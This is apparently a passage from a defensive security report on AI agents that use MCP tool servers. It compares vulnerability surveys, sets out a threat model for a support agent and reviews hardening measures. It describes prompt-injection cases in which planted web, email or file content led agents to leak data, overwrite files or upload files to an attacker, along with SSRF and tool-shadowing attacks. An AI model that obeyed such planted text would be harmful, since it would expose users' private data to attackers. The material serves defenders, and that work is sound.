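Some of the reports concern tools that are meant to run commands, including one of the paper's own examples, a terminal server whose tool accepts any command. Such a tool is dangerous if a stranger can influence the agent, but the operator who installed it presumably wanted the agent to run commands. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, excluded these tools from their survey of 39,884 repositories. To confirm a flaw, they also required a prompt that made a real agent carry out the attack, whereas Zha and colleagues' analysts called the tools directly. Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously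 unknown flaws, fewer than three per thousand repositories. This is a minimum, because they looked for only three types of flaw and their method couldn't trigger every one.

SCAN-MCP also missed many flaws. On the 100 sampled servers, AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP hadn't reported, and the language model on its own found 44. When Zha and colleagues turned off some of SCAN-MCP's filters, they confirmed 44 more flaws but had to check 519 reports instead of 150. The filters made the reports more reliable, but they also discarded real flaws.

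Finally, the code in a public repository may never have run outside its author's laptop. OX Security counted exposed servers but ran commands on only a few platforms. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and verified 68 flaws by hand. The set of live servers changes quickly, and 42 per cent of those that responded on 21 July were gone three days later.

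Padilla worked alone, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In one SSRF case, a tool took 11.9 seconds to answer when Padilla gave it the address of Amazon's metadata service, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service, but a blocked request can also be slow to fail, so the delay shows only that the tool tried to connect.

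### Surveys by Trend Micro and Ananto

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, describes a scan of more than 19,000 MCP repositories. Google's Gemini model reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers checked a random sample of 2,287 with a Claude model, then reviewed the 438 that remained. They judged 93 to be exploitable, about 4 per cent of the sample. SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database query, was the most common type, followed by remote code execution and path traversal.

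Oliveira and Fiser then applied the 4 per cent to the 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 have an exploitable flaw. This is a mistake, because 4 per cent is a share of reports, not repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 flaws, in at most 3 per cent of the repositories. The real number could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that Claude rejected.

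A later article from the same company, TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, matches these scan results with directory listings for 9,695 servers. The scan had flagged 5,832 of them, but missing authentication was the only issue on 3,573, and TrendAI set those aside. The other 2,259 servers had 4,982 issues, including 2,054 cases of missing authentication, 880 of arbitrary file access, 476 of command injection and 422 of SSRF.

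TrendAI calls the issues on the 2,259 servers confirmed, but they come from the earlier scan, and the article describes no separate check of all 4,982. ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Thousands of MCP Servers* (2026) exaggerated the result further by describing the 5,832 flagged servers as "vulnerable to critical security flaws", even though most only lacked authentication.

TrendAI also found that servers with a directory's verification badge had about as many issues on average as those without one. Issue counts also differed little by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. These results give operators no reason to treat a badge as evidence that a server is safe. Badges may still be useful, because if most of the flags were false alarms, verified servers could have fewer real flaws than unverified ones but a similar number of flags.

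*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran the tools instead of only reading their code. It started with 13,875 listed servers and kept those with at least ten stars that were written in Python or JavaScript. Most of these needed an account, depended on another service or failed to start. In the end, 273 servers had at least one tool that worked in the test. ToFu used each tool's description to decide what the tool should refuse, such as a file outside a permitted folder. It then sent the tool hostile arguments for 60 seconds and observed how it responded.

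ToFu produced 508 candidate flaws. The researchers rejected 103 on review and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified flaws on 118 servers, or 43 per cent of those tested. Most were fairly minor. In 115 cases, a tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58 an attacker could insert false entries into a log. The more serious flaws were 64 path traversals, seven cases of SSRF, five data leaks and three command injections. Some tools affected the researchers' own machine, including one that deleted files outside its workspace.

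### Why published rates differ so widely

Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers, so the choice of servers can't explain the differences between the results. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 servers, the code analyser CodeQL flagged 95, and a review by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. VIPER-MCP, which had to make an agent carry out the attack to confirm a flaw, confirmed flaws on 11. At least one of the six methods flagged 206 servers, although one of the methods tests for ordinary malfunctions. A researcher could therefore report a rate of 4 per cent or 75 per cent for the same servers, depending on the method.

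Much of the gap comes from false positives. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners flagged 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, but fewer than half of a sample of their alerts were correct. Smaller audits had similar results. For *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt reviewed 27 detections on 33 servers and considered six genuine. Nine of the 27 were on a browser tool and described things it was built to do, such as taking screenshots. In Commit's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found*, a scanner reported 862 findings on popular servers, and most were false.

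Researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Padilla reports that 91.8 per cent of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but many of these had another kind of login. In the one scan for which Padilla gives the figure, 106 of 464 servers, or 23 per cent, let a caller use tools without any credential. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, put the share at about 41 per cent of 7,973 live servers. Oliveira and Fiser didn't count missing authentication as a vulnerability.

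Tools that are meant to run code cause the same problem. When Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP, it counted an exploit against a tool for running AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, because the tool had run a script. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because running scripts was the tool's documented purpose.

The highest rates often come from companies that sell security products. Enkrypt AI reports critical flaws in one of every three servers and command injection in 28 per cent. *MCP-38* (2026) repeats an industry estimate of up to 30 per cent for SSRF. The table compares this estimate and the BlueRock Security scan mentioned earlier with the surveys above. "At most" marks percentages based on counts of flaws or reports, assuming each was on a different server.

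| Source | What it counted | Share of servers with SSRF |
|---|---|---|
| BlueRock Security | Servers a scanner flagged | 36.7% |
| MCP-38 | Industry estimate | Up to 30% |
| Zha and colleagues | 3,067 reports, mostly unchecked | At most 30% |
| Padilla | 29 live servers flagged, not all verified | 7% |
| TrendAI | 422 issues from an AI scan | At most 4.4% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 7 flaws verified by hand | At most 2.6% |

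The rate that researchers verified by hand is the lowest, and probably an underestimate. Ananto and colleagues' main test missed five SSRF flaws in one WordPress server and couldn't properly test tools that needed an account. The true rate for public servers is more likely several per cent than a third.

A clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe, because scanners can miss real dangers even when they raise many false alarms. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan detected only four of 120 servers that researchers had built to be malicious. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Cisco scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of the sessions in which somebody had tampered with the server and 16.3 per cent of the harmless ones, so its alerts were no better than chance. It read only the tools' descriptions, which an attacker can leave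 unchanged while changing the code.

The public CVE catalogue has the opposite problem, because it includes only flaws that someone has reported and registered. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 genuine MCP flaws among 119 possible entries in February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counted 53 flaws on 45 servers by combining catalogue entries with GitHub reports. Sun and colleagues' survey alone led to 67 new CVE numbers, so the earlier counts mainly reflect how little anyone had searched for flaws.

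### How much of this applies to agents without code execution

None of these surveys records whether the agents that use a server also have a code interpreter, but Zha and colleagues' categories allow a rough estimate of the share of flaws that matter to agents without one. Broken access control and SSRF together account for 45 per cent of their reports. These are mostly problems with files and web requests, so they matter even when an agent has no shell.

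Injection accounts for another 32 per cent, but Zha and colleagues don't separate terminal tools that accept any command from narrow tools that run commands unexpectedly. Only the second kind is relevant here, because an agent with a terminal tool can already run code. Semantic Kernel's hotel search was one example, and Sun and colleagues found another in Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Bytebot's tool for writing files put the file's path into a shell command, so an attacker who could influence the path could run commands as administrator inside the container.

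So at least half of the reported flaws probably apply to agents without code execution. The share of affected servers is harder to estimate, because a server with a flawed file tool may also offer a shell, and an attacker who can use the shell hardly needs the flaw. Padilla counted 687 shell tools among 640 live servers, though one server may offer several.

Verified cases of narrow tools that run commands are much rarer. Ananto and colleagues found only three command injections, one of them on a server called `mcp-server-commands`, which may well be meant to run commands. They found more than twenty times as many path traversals. TrendAI's unverified counts show a smaller gap in the same direction, with 1,302 issues involving file access or SSRF and 577 involving injected commands or code. If the retailer installs a community-made ticket or fetch server, a flaw in it is therefore more likely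 to expose files or internal systems than to run an attacker's commands directly.

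## What the cases share: a threat model for agents without code execution

An operator can learn more about who could attack a particular agent, and what they would gain, from the cases so far than from a count of common flaws. The table compares thirteen of these cases. Where only researchers are known to have used a flaw, it lists what an attacker could have obtained.

| Case | Agent's tools | What acted on the attacker's input | What the attacker needed first | Whose authority | Loss or exposure | Would a sandbox around an interpreter have helped? |
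|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel hotel search | One search function | Framework's filter code | Influence over the agent's input | Agent process | Host and the process's keys | No |
| Semantic Kernel download | Interpreter, file transfer | Download function on the host | Influence over the agent's input | Agent process | Files on the host, then code execution | No, it had one |
| Git and Filesystem servers | Git tools, file writing | Git | Text the agent would read | Tool servers' account | Files, then commands on the host | No |
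| Custom GPTs | Web requests | OpenAI's request code | Ability to build a custom GPT | OpenAI's cloud machine | Cloud token | No |
| Copilot Studio | Web requests | Microsoft's request code | Ability to build an assistant | Microsoft's cloud machine | Keys to an internal database | No |
| Google's MCP Toolbox | Database and web requests | Web client that followed redirects | Influence over a tool call | Toolbox's host | Internal systems | No |
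| STDIO settings forms | Any | Launcher | Access to the form, sometimes without an account | Platform's account | Commands on the server | No |
| Windsurf | Code editing | Launcher | Web content the assistant would read | User's account | Commands on the user's computer | No |
| Langflow, October 2026 | Any | Login code and workflow runner | Network access | Langflow superuser | Server and stored keys | Partly |
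| Smithery | Any | Build service | Ability to submit a tool server | Smithery's cloud token | Control of 3,243 applications | No |
| GitLab tool server | GitLab tools | Upload tool | Network access | Owner of the GitLab token | The token itself | No |
| Drift | Website chat | Salesforce and Google, which accepted stolen tokens | Access to Drift's cloud environment | Drift's customers | Customer records, some email | No |
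| EchoLeak | Search of mail and files | Model, browser and a Teams service | An employee's email address | The employee | Private data in the model's context | No |

Only two rows in the last column really test sandboxing, because most of these agents had no interpreter to put in a sandbox. In the Semantic Kernel download case, the sandbox contained the code, but a function on the host transferred the file out. In Langflow, a sandbox around the workflows' Python code would have kept that code away from the host, though an attacker with full control of the application could probably still have used its stored keys.

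The column on what the attacker needed is more useful. In seven of the thirteen cases, the attacker needed only an account, a network connection or a way into a supplier, so a model better at resisting deception would have made no difference. Researchers choose which products to examine, so seven in thirteen is not an estimate of how often attacks begin this way. But a threat model that covered only prompt injection would leave out about half the cases in the table.

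### What removing the interpreter changes

An agent that doesn't need an interpreter is safer without one. In Goel's experiment, the agent used its shell in four of ten runs of a task that needed only file tools. In another scenario, it accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs.

An interpreter lets whoever controls the model run arbitrary computation. For example, an injected instruction could make the agent search a million records for passwords, then compress and encrypt the results. Without an interpreter, the model can still do small calculations in its own text, but every action outside the conversation requires a tool call, which a permission check can count or block.

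The attacker also loses the ability to write new tools during the attack. If a request to an internal address fails, an agent with an interpreter can write a program that tries every address on the network. The support agent would have to make those requests one by one, through a tool that may not support the protocol the attacker needs.

Without code execution, it is also harder to attack the kernel directly. Exploiting a kernel bug usually takes an unusual series of system calls, which an attacker could make by running their own program. A fetch tool also makes system calls, but the attacker normally chooses only the address it fetches.

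Finally, an interpreter can leak data. Check Point Research found a hidden outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs Python code, although OpenAI had designed that environment to prevent internet access.

An attacker who finds a flaw like the one in the hotel search regains all of this. Other attackers can do without it, as the Drift thieves did by running their export program outside any agent.

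An agent without code execution still has its files, network position, credentials, outgoing channels and launcher, and an attacker could exploit each of these in at least one case in the table. Some agents can also start programs elsewhere. Goel describes agents that trigger a company's build and release jobs, which may run with production credentials that the agents lack.

Users may watch these remaining tools less closely. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified 31 types of attack on agents that use MCP and tested many of them. Attacks through files were more likely to succeed because file operations could run without the user's confirmation, whereas malicious code usually needed explicit approval. Those were the settings of 2025 applications, and an operator can change them. But an application that asks for confirmation only before running code may never ask for it if the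 agent has no interpreter.

### Assets and trust boundaries

A threat model sets out what is worth protecting, where untrusted data enters and who might attack. Zha and colleagues count the host's files, secrets and processes as assets. They also count tool outputs and the model's context, because someone who can forge these can mislead the model. The retailer's assets also include its customers' personal data, their trust in email from the support address, and the money it spends on model calls.

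The threat models published by Zha and colleagues and by Goel each cover only part of the table. Zha and colleagues assume an honest tool server and exclude insiders, so their model leaves out a supplier that thieves have taken over. Goel assumes that the underlying systems work correctly, which excludes flaws like Semantic Kernel's. These limits are reasonable for a study of one problem, but an operator faces all of these attacks at once.

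A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that different people control or that have different permissions. The support agent has several:

- Customers' text enters the model's context. Software can label this text, but it can't make the model ignore instructions in it.
- The model's arguments enter the tools' code. This is where the hotel search failed.
- The tools' requests leave for the network, sometimes with a credential attached.
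- The model's answer enters the worker's browser.
- Configuration entries and software packages determine which programs start.
- The email vendor and the helpdesk company hold data and credentials on their own machines.

The agent process and the two local tool servers all run as `agent` in one container, so nothing enforces a boundary between the process and the servers, though a diagram of the agent would probably also show one there.

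### Four attackers

An attacker who writes content that the agent reads needs the least access. For the support agent, this could be any customer, or anyone who can change a courier's tracking page. This attacker can't call a tool directly and may not see the result, so the attack depends on the model following the text and on there being a way to send data out.

A user of the agent can give it instructions openly and may be able to configure it. Krut was in this position with custom GPTs. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-66201* describes the same type of flaw in LibreChat, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT. A signed-in user could supply a crafted description of an outside service and have the model call it, which gave the user access to addresses that only the server could reach. LibreChat's developers fixed this in version 0.8.1-rc2.

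A user may not need to exploit a flaw if the agent has more access than the user does. Goel gives the example of a company-wide assistant that retrieves source code under its own credentials, including code the user isn't allowed to open. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

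A network caller sends requests directly to a tool server or to the application around the agent, as an attacker could with the GitLab server and Langflow. Attackers do look for such systems. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reports 10,479 attempts in one week to exploit a flaw in a third-party ChatGPT application, although the flaw was rated only medium severity. All the attempts came from a single IP address, and the count doesn't show how many worked.

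The supplier or host may be dishonest, or it may be an honest company that somebody has broken into, as in the Drift and Klue thefts. In either case, the attacker can take stored credentials or change what a tool returns. Guo and colleagues also describe a "shadowing" attack, in which a malicious tool's description changes how the model uses a different, harmless tool. The user never has to call the malicious tool, because the model reads every description.

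Suppliers hold credentials even when the protocol offers a safer alternative. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, which lets servers use short-term credentials with limited permissions. But Trail of Bits points out that many of the services behind the tools don't support OAuth, so their users have to hand over long-term API keys.

An attacker of one type can also become another type. Someone who steals a support worker's password can act as a user, and someone who breaks into a search server can write content that the model reads.

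### The support agent's risks in order

This ranking weighs how easily someone could carry out each attack against how much they would gain.

1. **A customer's ticket makes the agent leak data or send harmful email.** Anyone can submit tickets, as often as they like, and the attack needs no software flaw. The agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and it could also send phishing messages from the retailer's real support address.
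2. **Thieves take credentials or data from a supplier.** With the email vendor's token, they could read the whole mailbox. The retailer can do little to prevent the break-in, although most suppliers won't have one in any given year.
3. **The fetch server reaches the metadata service or the article database.** The attacker needs a successful injection and a fetch server that doesn't check addresses properly. If the cloud machine's identity has broad permissions, this risk belongs at the top.
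4. **A flaw in the ticket server exposes files.** Customers choose the names of their attachments, so they might exploit a path flaw without deceiving the model. The agent process's keys would probably be within reach. This ranks below the fetch server because it takes a mistake in one server's code, whereas ordinary web clients connect to internal addresses by default.
5. **An attacker runs commands through a tool's argument or a configuration entry.** This would expose everything in the container, but surveys have verified few such flaws in narrow tools.
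6. **A worker misuses the agent.** The shared token may let a worker read tickets that the helpdesk would otherwise hide. The retailer knows who its workers are, however, and they already have access to many tickets.
7. **Someone escapes from the container through a kernel bug.** They would first have to run code inside it, and by then they could take most of what the retailer wants to protect.

Injection ranks above suppliers here, though the order is debatable. Injections are hard to spot in logs, so the public record probably understates them, and the retailer's ticket queue is open to anyone at any time. The public record alone would put suppliers first, because the Drift theft had many confirmed victims and EchoLeak has none.

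The list omits network callers because the local tool servers communicate over standard input and output and don't accept network connections. If the retailer ran the ticket server in network mode without requiring a login, as in the GitLab server's example deployment, network callers would rank near the top.

### The lethal trifecta

A full threat model takes time to build, so researchers have proposed simple rules for spotting dangerous combinations of capabilities. One rule is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in the same agent, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others.

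The rule doesn't depend on a low injection rate. Willison says guardrail products often advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. In a later test that supports this distrust, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) reports that they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

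An operator who checked for the trifecta's three capabilities would have seen the danger in how agents used GitHub's official MCP server, even without knowing of any attack. That server alone could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes), which could leak the private data. The same check would also have flagged EchoLeak if the operator counted loading an image as external communication, as Willison does.

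It doesn't cover the argument injection in Anthropic's Git server, which let a malicious web page make an agent overwrite a user's files even if the agent had no way to send anything out. It also doesn't cover phishing from the retailer's support address, because the attacker can supply both the message and the recipients, and no private data has to leave.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills this gap by broadening the last condition. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

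- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. In the Git server file-overwriting case, the agent needed such a check because it read a stranger's page, had access to the user's files and could change them.

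Meta gives the example of an email assistant. It could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work without sensitive data, which removes B. To remove C, it could write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. A support desk has to read strangers' messages and customers' records, so only removing C suits the retailer. The restriction would have to cover the fetch tool and the browser page as well as email. Meta's example of a travel assistant includes a limit of this kind, as the agent does not visit web addresses it has constructed.

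Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled any combination of two properties as safe. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and changes state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

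Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule more consistent but harder and slower to apply, because the operator first has to check the agent's network position. A web-research agent with no private data appears to have only A and C. If it runs on a cloud machine where it can reach the metadata service, it also has B, but its list of tools doesn't show this.

The Rule of Two fails more completely in the hotel search case. Judged by its one tool, the agent processed untrustworthy input but only read a list of hotels. Even if an operator had counted the keys in the agent process as property B, the agent would have had only two properties. The flaw in the framework added the third by letting the attacker run commands. Both the trifecta and the Rule of Two are based on what an agent's tools are supposed to do, so neither accounts for a tool that does more.

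An older rule comes closer, a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Meta's rule takes its name from it. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that Chromium code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Chromium's developers apply this to individual pieces of code. If building a program out of a stranger's text counts as an unsafe way to write code, the hotel filter had all three. An operator could reasonably use Meta's rule for the whole agent and something like Chromium's for each tool.

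The rule is also weak because it covers only one session at a time. Goel warns that an agent's changes to files or databases can affect later operations. One session could save a stranger's instructions in a help article, and another could then read that article as trusted material, even if each session followed the rule. The Drift theft didn't involve an agent session. Meta doesn't present the rule as complete and says it supplements, rather than replaces, least privilege (giving each component only the permissions it needs).

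### When heavy isolation buys little

Some agents don't need their tools in separate virtual machines behind strict network rules. For example, the retailer might have another agent with two functions, one that returns a shop's opening hours and one that returns the stock of a product. Both accept only identifiers from a fixed list and read data that the retailer already publishes.

An attacker who fully controls this model can look up opening hours and make the model give wrong answers, which no sandbox prevents. A virtual machine for each function would use more memory and give the retailer another system to configure and patch. Goel adds that sandboxes can block legitimate operations. The retailer would do better to spend the effort of maintaining those machines on the support agent.

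Microsoft (2026) gives some support to this view by stating, "The tools you expose define your attacker's affected scope." That is too simple as a general rule, since the attacker's scope also includes whatever the process holds and can reach. For the opening-hours agent, the argument against heavy isolation is sound if these conditions hold:

- The code compares each argument with known values and never builds a command, query, file path or web address from free text.
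- The functions change nothing and return only data that everyone who can use the agent may see.
- The process that runs them holds no valuable credentials and can't reach the metadata service or internal systems.
- The page shows answers as plain text, or the conversation contains nothing private that an image address could carry away.
- Only trusted staff can add tools, change what the launcher starts or update the software.

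The condition about credentials is the hardest to meet. Even this simple agent needs a key for its model provider, and a thief could use that key to run up a large bill. If the functions run inside the agent process, a flaw in either function could expose the key. The retailer could run them in a separate process under a different account, which uses far fewer resources than a virtual machine, or accept the risk and set a low spending limit on the key.

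Someone also has to check in the code that the conditions hold. The hotel agent had only a read-only function with a typed argument and a list of hotels, so an operator could easily have decided that it needed no isolation. But it failed the condition about free text, in a part of the framework that the operator didn't write and probably never read. Isolation limits the damage from this kind of mistake, and its value depends on how much damage a compromised process could do. For a hotel agent on an otherwise empty machine, the loss might be an afternoon spent rebuilding the machine. In the support agent's container, the same flaw would expose the helpdesk token and every ticket it gives access to.

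## Hardening: which measures would have stopped which case

Nearly all of the thirteen cases in the comparison had a known preventive measure, and several of these measures needed only a few lines of code. But no single measure would have stopped even half of the cases, and the operator often didn't control the code where the measure belonged.

### What a tool accepts

An attacker can do little with a narrow argument, such as a courier's name from a fixed list instead of a full web address. The NSA advises developers to check every argument against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use it. The context matters most, because only someone who knew that the hotel search tool put the city into Python code could have seen the danger.

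Checks of this kind would have stopped the hotel search and the argument injection in Anthropic's Git server. They make the agent somewhat less flexible, because it can't look up a parcel with a courier that isn't on the list. They also don't help when a valid value is used for a bad purpose, such as a stranger's working email address.

A tool that takes a file path should work out the file's real location and then check that it is inside a permitted folder. Anthropic warns that the order matters, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. This check would have stopped the Semantic Kernel download and the Smithery build flaw, and it would close the remaining gap in the GitLab server's upload tool.

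Developers sometimes get path checks wrong, as happened with the Filesystem server, so an operator should enforce the same limit from outside the server. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Code that the agent runs can access only the folders the user has selected, which Cowork can attach as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. A flawed check then exposes only the contents of those folders.

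### What a tool can reach

If the support agent's ticket server, fetch server and agent process each ran under a separate Linux account, a compromised ticket server normally couldn't read the agent process's memory, environment variables or private files. This is probably the easiest improvement the retailer could make. Separate accounts wouldn't have protected the GitLab token, because the flawed server itself had to hold it.

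The NSA also recommends operating-system rules, such as seccomp and AppArmor on Linux, that restrict what each tool may do. The support agent's tool servers never need to start another program, so the retailer can block them from doing so. In the hotel demonstration, a similar rule could have stopped the calculator from starting, but the attacker's Python code would still have run in the agent process, with access to its keys.

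Files that other programs treat as instructions need more protection than ordinary data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* tells operators to block an agent from writing to its own configuration files, wherever they are, and not to let users approve exceptions. That would have stopped the Windsurf attack. Protecting Git's configuration in the same way would also have stopped the attack that combined the Git and Filesystem servers.

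Read-only access doesn't help if a file is malicious when it arrives. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to exploit Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct one, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command that Claude Code ran at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits to read such files until the user says they trust the folder.

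Egress control restricts which addresses a component can contact, whatever its own code does. In the custom GPT, Copilot Studio and Toolbox cases, the tools' own checks failed on redirects, but a network rule that blocked the metadata service would still have worked. The rule has to apply to the fetching component alone, because other parts of the system may need internal addresses, as the Toolbox does to reach its databases.

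NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, because a lookup alone can leak data. An attacker who owns a domain can read every name that programs look up under it, so they could steal a customer's phone number by having an agent look up a name that contains it.

An attacker can still send data out through a domain on the permitted list. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so that address was on its list. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as granting access to everything the domain offers, and its new proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The Teams service in EchoLeak was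 also a permitted destination.

### Credentials and logins

A credential proxy is a separate program that holds a key and adds it to a tool's requests. The tool server never has the key, so a flaw that lets an attacker read the server's files can't reveal it. A proxy would have prevented the theft of the GitLab server's token. An attacker who controls the tool server can still send requests through the proxy, but only while they have that control. The proxy can also refuse operations that the tool doesn't need.

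Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's credential store and gives the virtual machine a single-session token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately. NVIDIA similarly recommends starting each sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the current task needs.

Narrow token permissions would have helped most at Smithery. Short token lifetimes help less when a service runs unattended. Drift needed access to its customers' Salesforce data at any hour, so it would have had to store a way to renew expired tokens, and the thieves might have taken that too. Drift's customers could have had Salesforce accept the tokens only from Drift's own network addresses. This would have blocked an export from the thieves' machines, but not one run from inside Drift's cloud environment.

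For STDIO launches, the operator's staff should write the command and keep it in a file that neither the agent nor its users can change. Requiring a login would have stopped the attacks on Langflow and the GitLab server.

MCP had no rules for logging in when Anthropic released it. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the later changes. The March 2025 version added a framework based on OAuth. Since June 2025, a client has had to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another service. The November 2025 version also let clients identify themselves to a login service through a document published at a web address.

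The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol addresses confusion between login services. If a response names the service that issued it, the client must check that name, and it must never reuse one service's credentials with another. The new version also marks the older client registration method for removal, with at least twelve months' notice.

These are improvements, but they would have stopped few of the cases. Authentication in MCP remains optional, as the NSA points out, so a server such as the GitLab one can still run without it. The issuer check depends on login services including their name, which they "should" do but don't have to. A local server started over STDIO doesn't use this login process. The rules cover the connection between the client and the tool server, not the tokens that a supplier such as Drift holds for systems behind it.

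### Answers, approval and alerts

If the support worker's page displayed answers as plain text, an attack like EchoLeak could not make it load an image. The worker would lose clickable links and formatting, a small loss for a support desk. A page that needs images should load them only from the retailer's own server, and that server must not fetch other URLs on request.

Human approval is the usual protection against a valid but harmful action, such as an email to the wrong person. It works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. When Anthropic added a sandbox and stopped asking about actions inside it, requests fell by 84 per cent. NVIDIA adds that software should never remember an approval, because an attacker can exploit it later.

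*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests requiring approval only for actions that need it. An agent could read harmless data freely, ask for a light confirmation before changing the user's own files, and require strong authentication before doing anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. This suits a support desk, where reading each outgoing email is part of a worker's normal job. If workers also had to approve every search, they would soon stop checking the requests.

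Alerts on unexpected child processes are more useful for agents without an interpreter than for those with one. A coding agent starts new programs all day, so a malicious one doesn't stand out. The support agent starts only its two tool servers, so any other program is a sign of an attack or a fault. Such an alert would have caught the calculator in the hotel demonstration and the shell that Git started for a malicious filter. It wouldn't detect code that ran entirely inside the agent process, a request to the metadata service, or data sent out through an image.

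For those attacks, an operator needs records of the calls themselves. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. The log will contain customers' data, so it also needs protection.

For each case, the table's middle column lists measures that would probably have stopped the attack, and the last column lists those that would have reduced the damage.

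| Case | Would have stopped it | Would have reduced the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel hotel search | Comparing the city as a value, never as code | Running the search in a process without keys |
| Semantic Kernel download | Path check, or not offering the function to the model | Write access to one folder only |
| Git and Filesystem servers | Read-only Git configuration | A separate container for each server |
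| Custom GPTs, Copilot Studio, Google's MCP Toolbox | Checking every redirect, or blocking internal addresses on the network | Few permissions for the cloud machine's identity |
| STDIO settings forms | Fixed launch commands | A separate machine for each customer |
| Windsurf | Read-only configuration file | Sandbox around everything the editor starts |
| Langflow, October 2026 | Login required by default | Keys held outside the server |
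| Smithery | Path check on the build folder | Token limited to the image store |
| GitLab tool server | Login, together with a path check on uploads | Token held by a proxy |
| Drift | Nothing that customers fully controlled | Narrow tokens that work only from Drift's addresses |
| EchoLeak | Plain-text answers | Keeping outsiders' email out of searches of internal files |

### Four levels of isolation

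These measures limit the damage from a flawed tool only if something separates that tool from the rest of the agent. An operator can choose among four main levels of separation.

| Level | What it adds | What it costs | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function in the agent process | Nothing | Nothing | The function compares its arguments with known values and returns harmless data |
| Separate process with its own account | Protects the agent process's keys, memory and private files | A little memory and some setup | The tool handles a stranger's text, or the agent process holds keys the tool doesn't need |
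| Container | Gives the tool its own view of the files and its own network rules | An image to build and patch, and a slightly slower start | The tool contacts the network or saves files |
| Small virtual machine | Gives the tool its own kernel | More memory, a slower start and harder monitoring | The tool runs strangers' code, or customers who don't trust each other share the hardware |

Moving from a shared process to a separate account gives the most protection for the least effort. If the hotel search had run in a separate process under its own account, an attacker who exploited it would not have obtained the agent process's keys.

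Speed is rarely a good reason to avoid containers. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compared five tool servers with and without a container. The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to start-up and, on average, less than a millisecond to operations such as reading a file. A tool server usually starts only once per session, and each call to the model takes far longer than these delays. The larger burden is building the container images and keeping them up to date.

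NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, which lets an attacker target the host's kernel directly. This reason is much weaker for the support agent, which has no interpreter. It becomes stronger if a tool converts complicated files from strangers, such as scanned documents or videos, because a bug in the converter could let an attacker run code. gVisor is a reasonable compromise in that case, though NVIDIA considers it potentially weaker than a full virtual machine.

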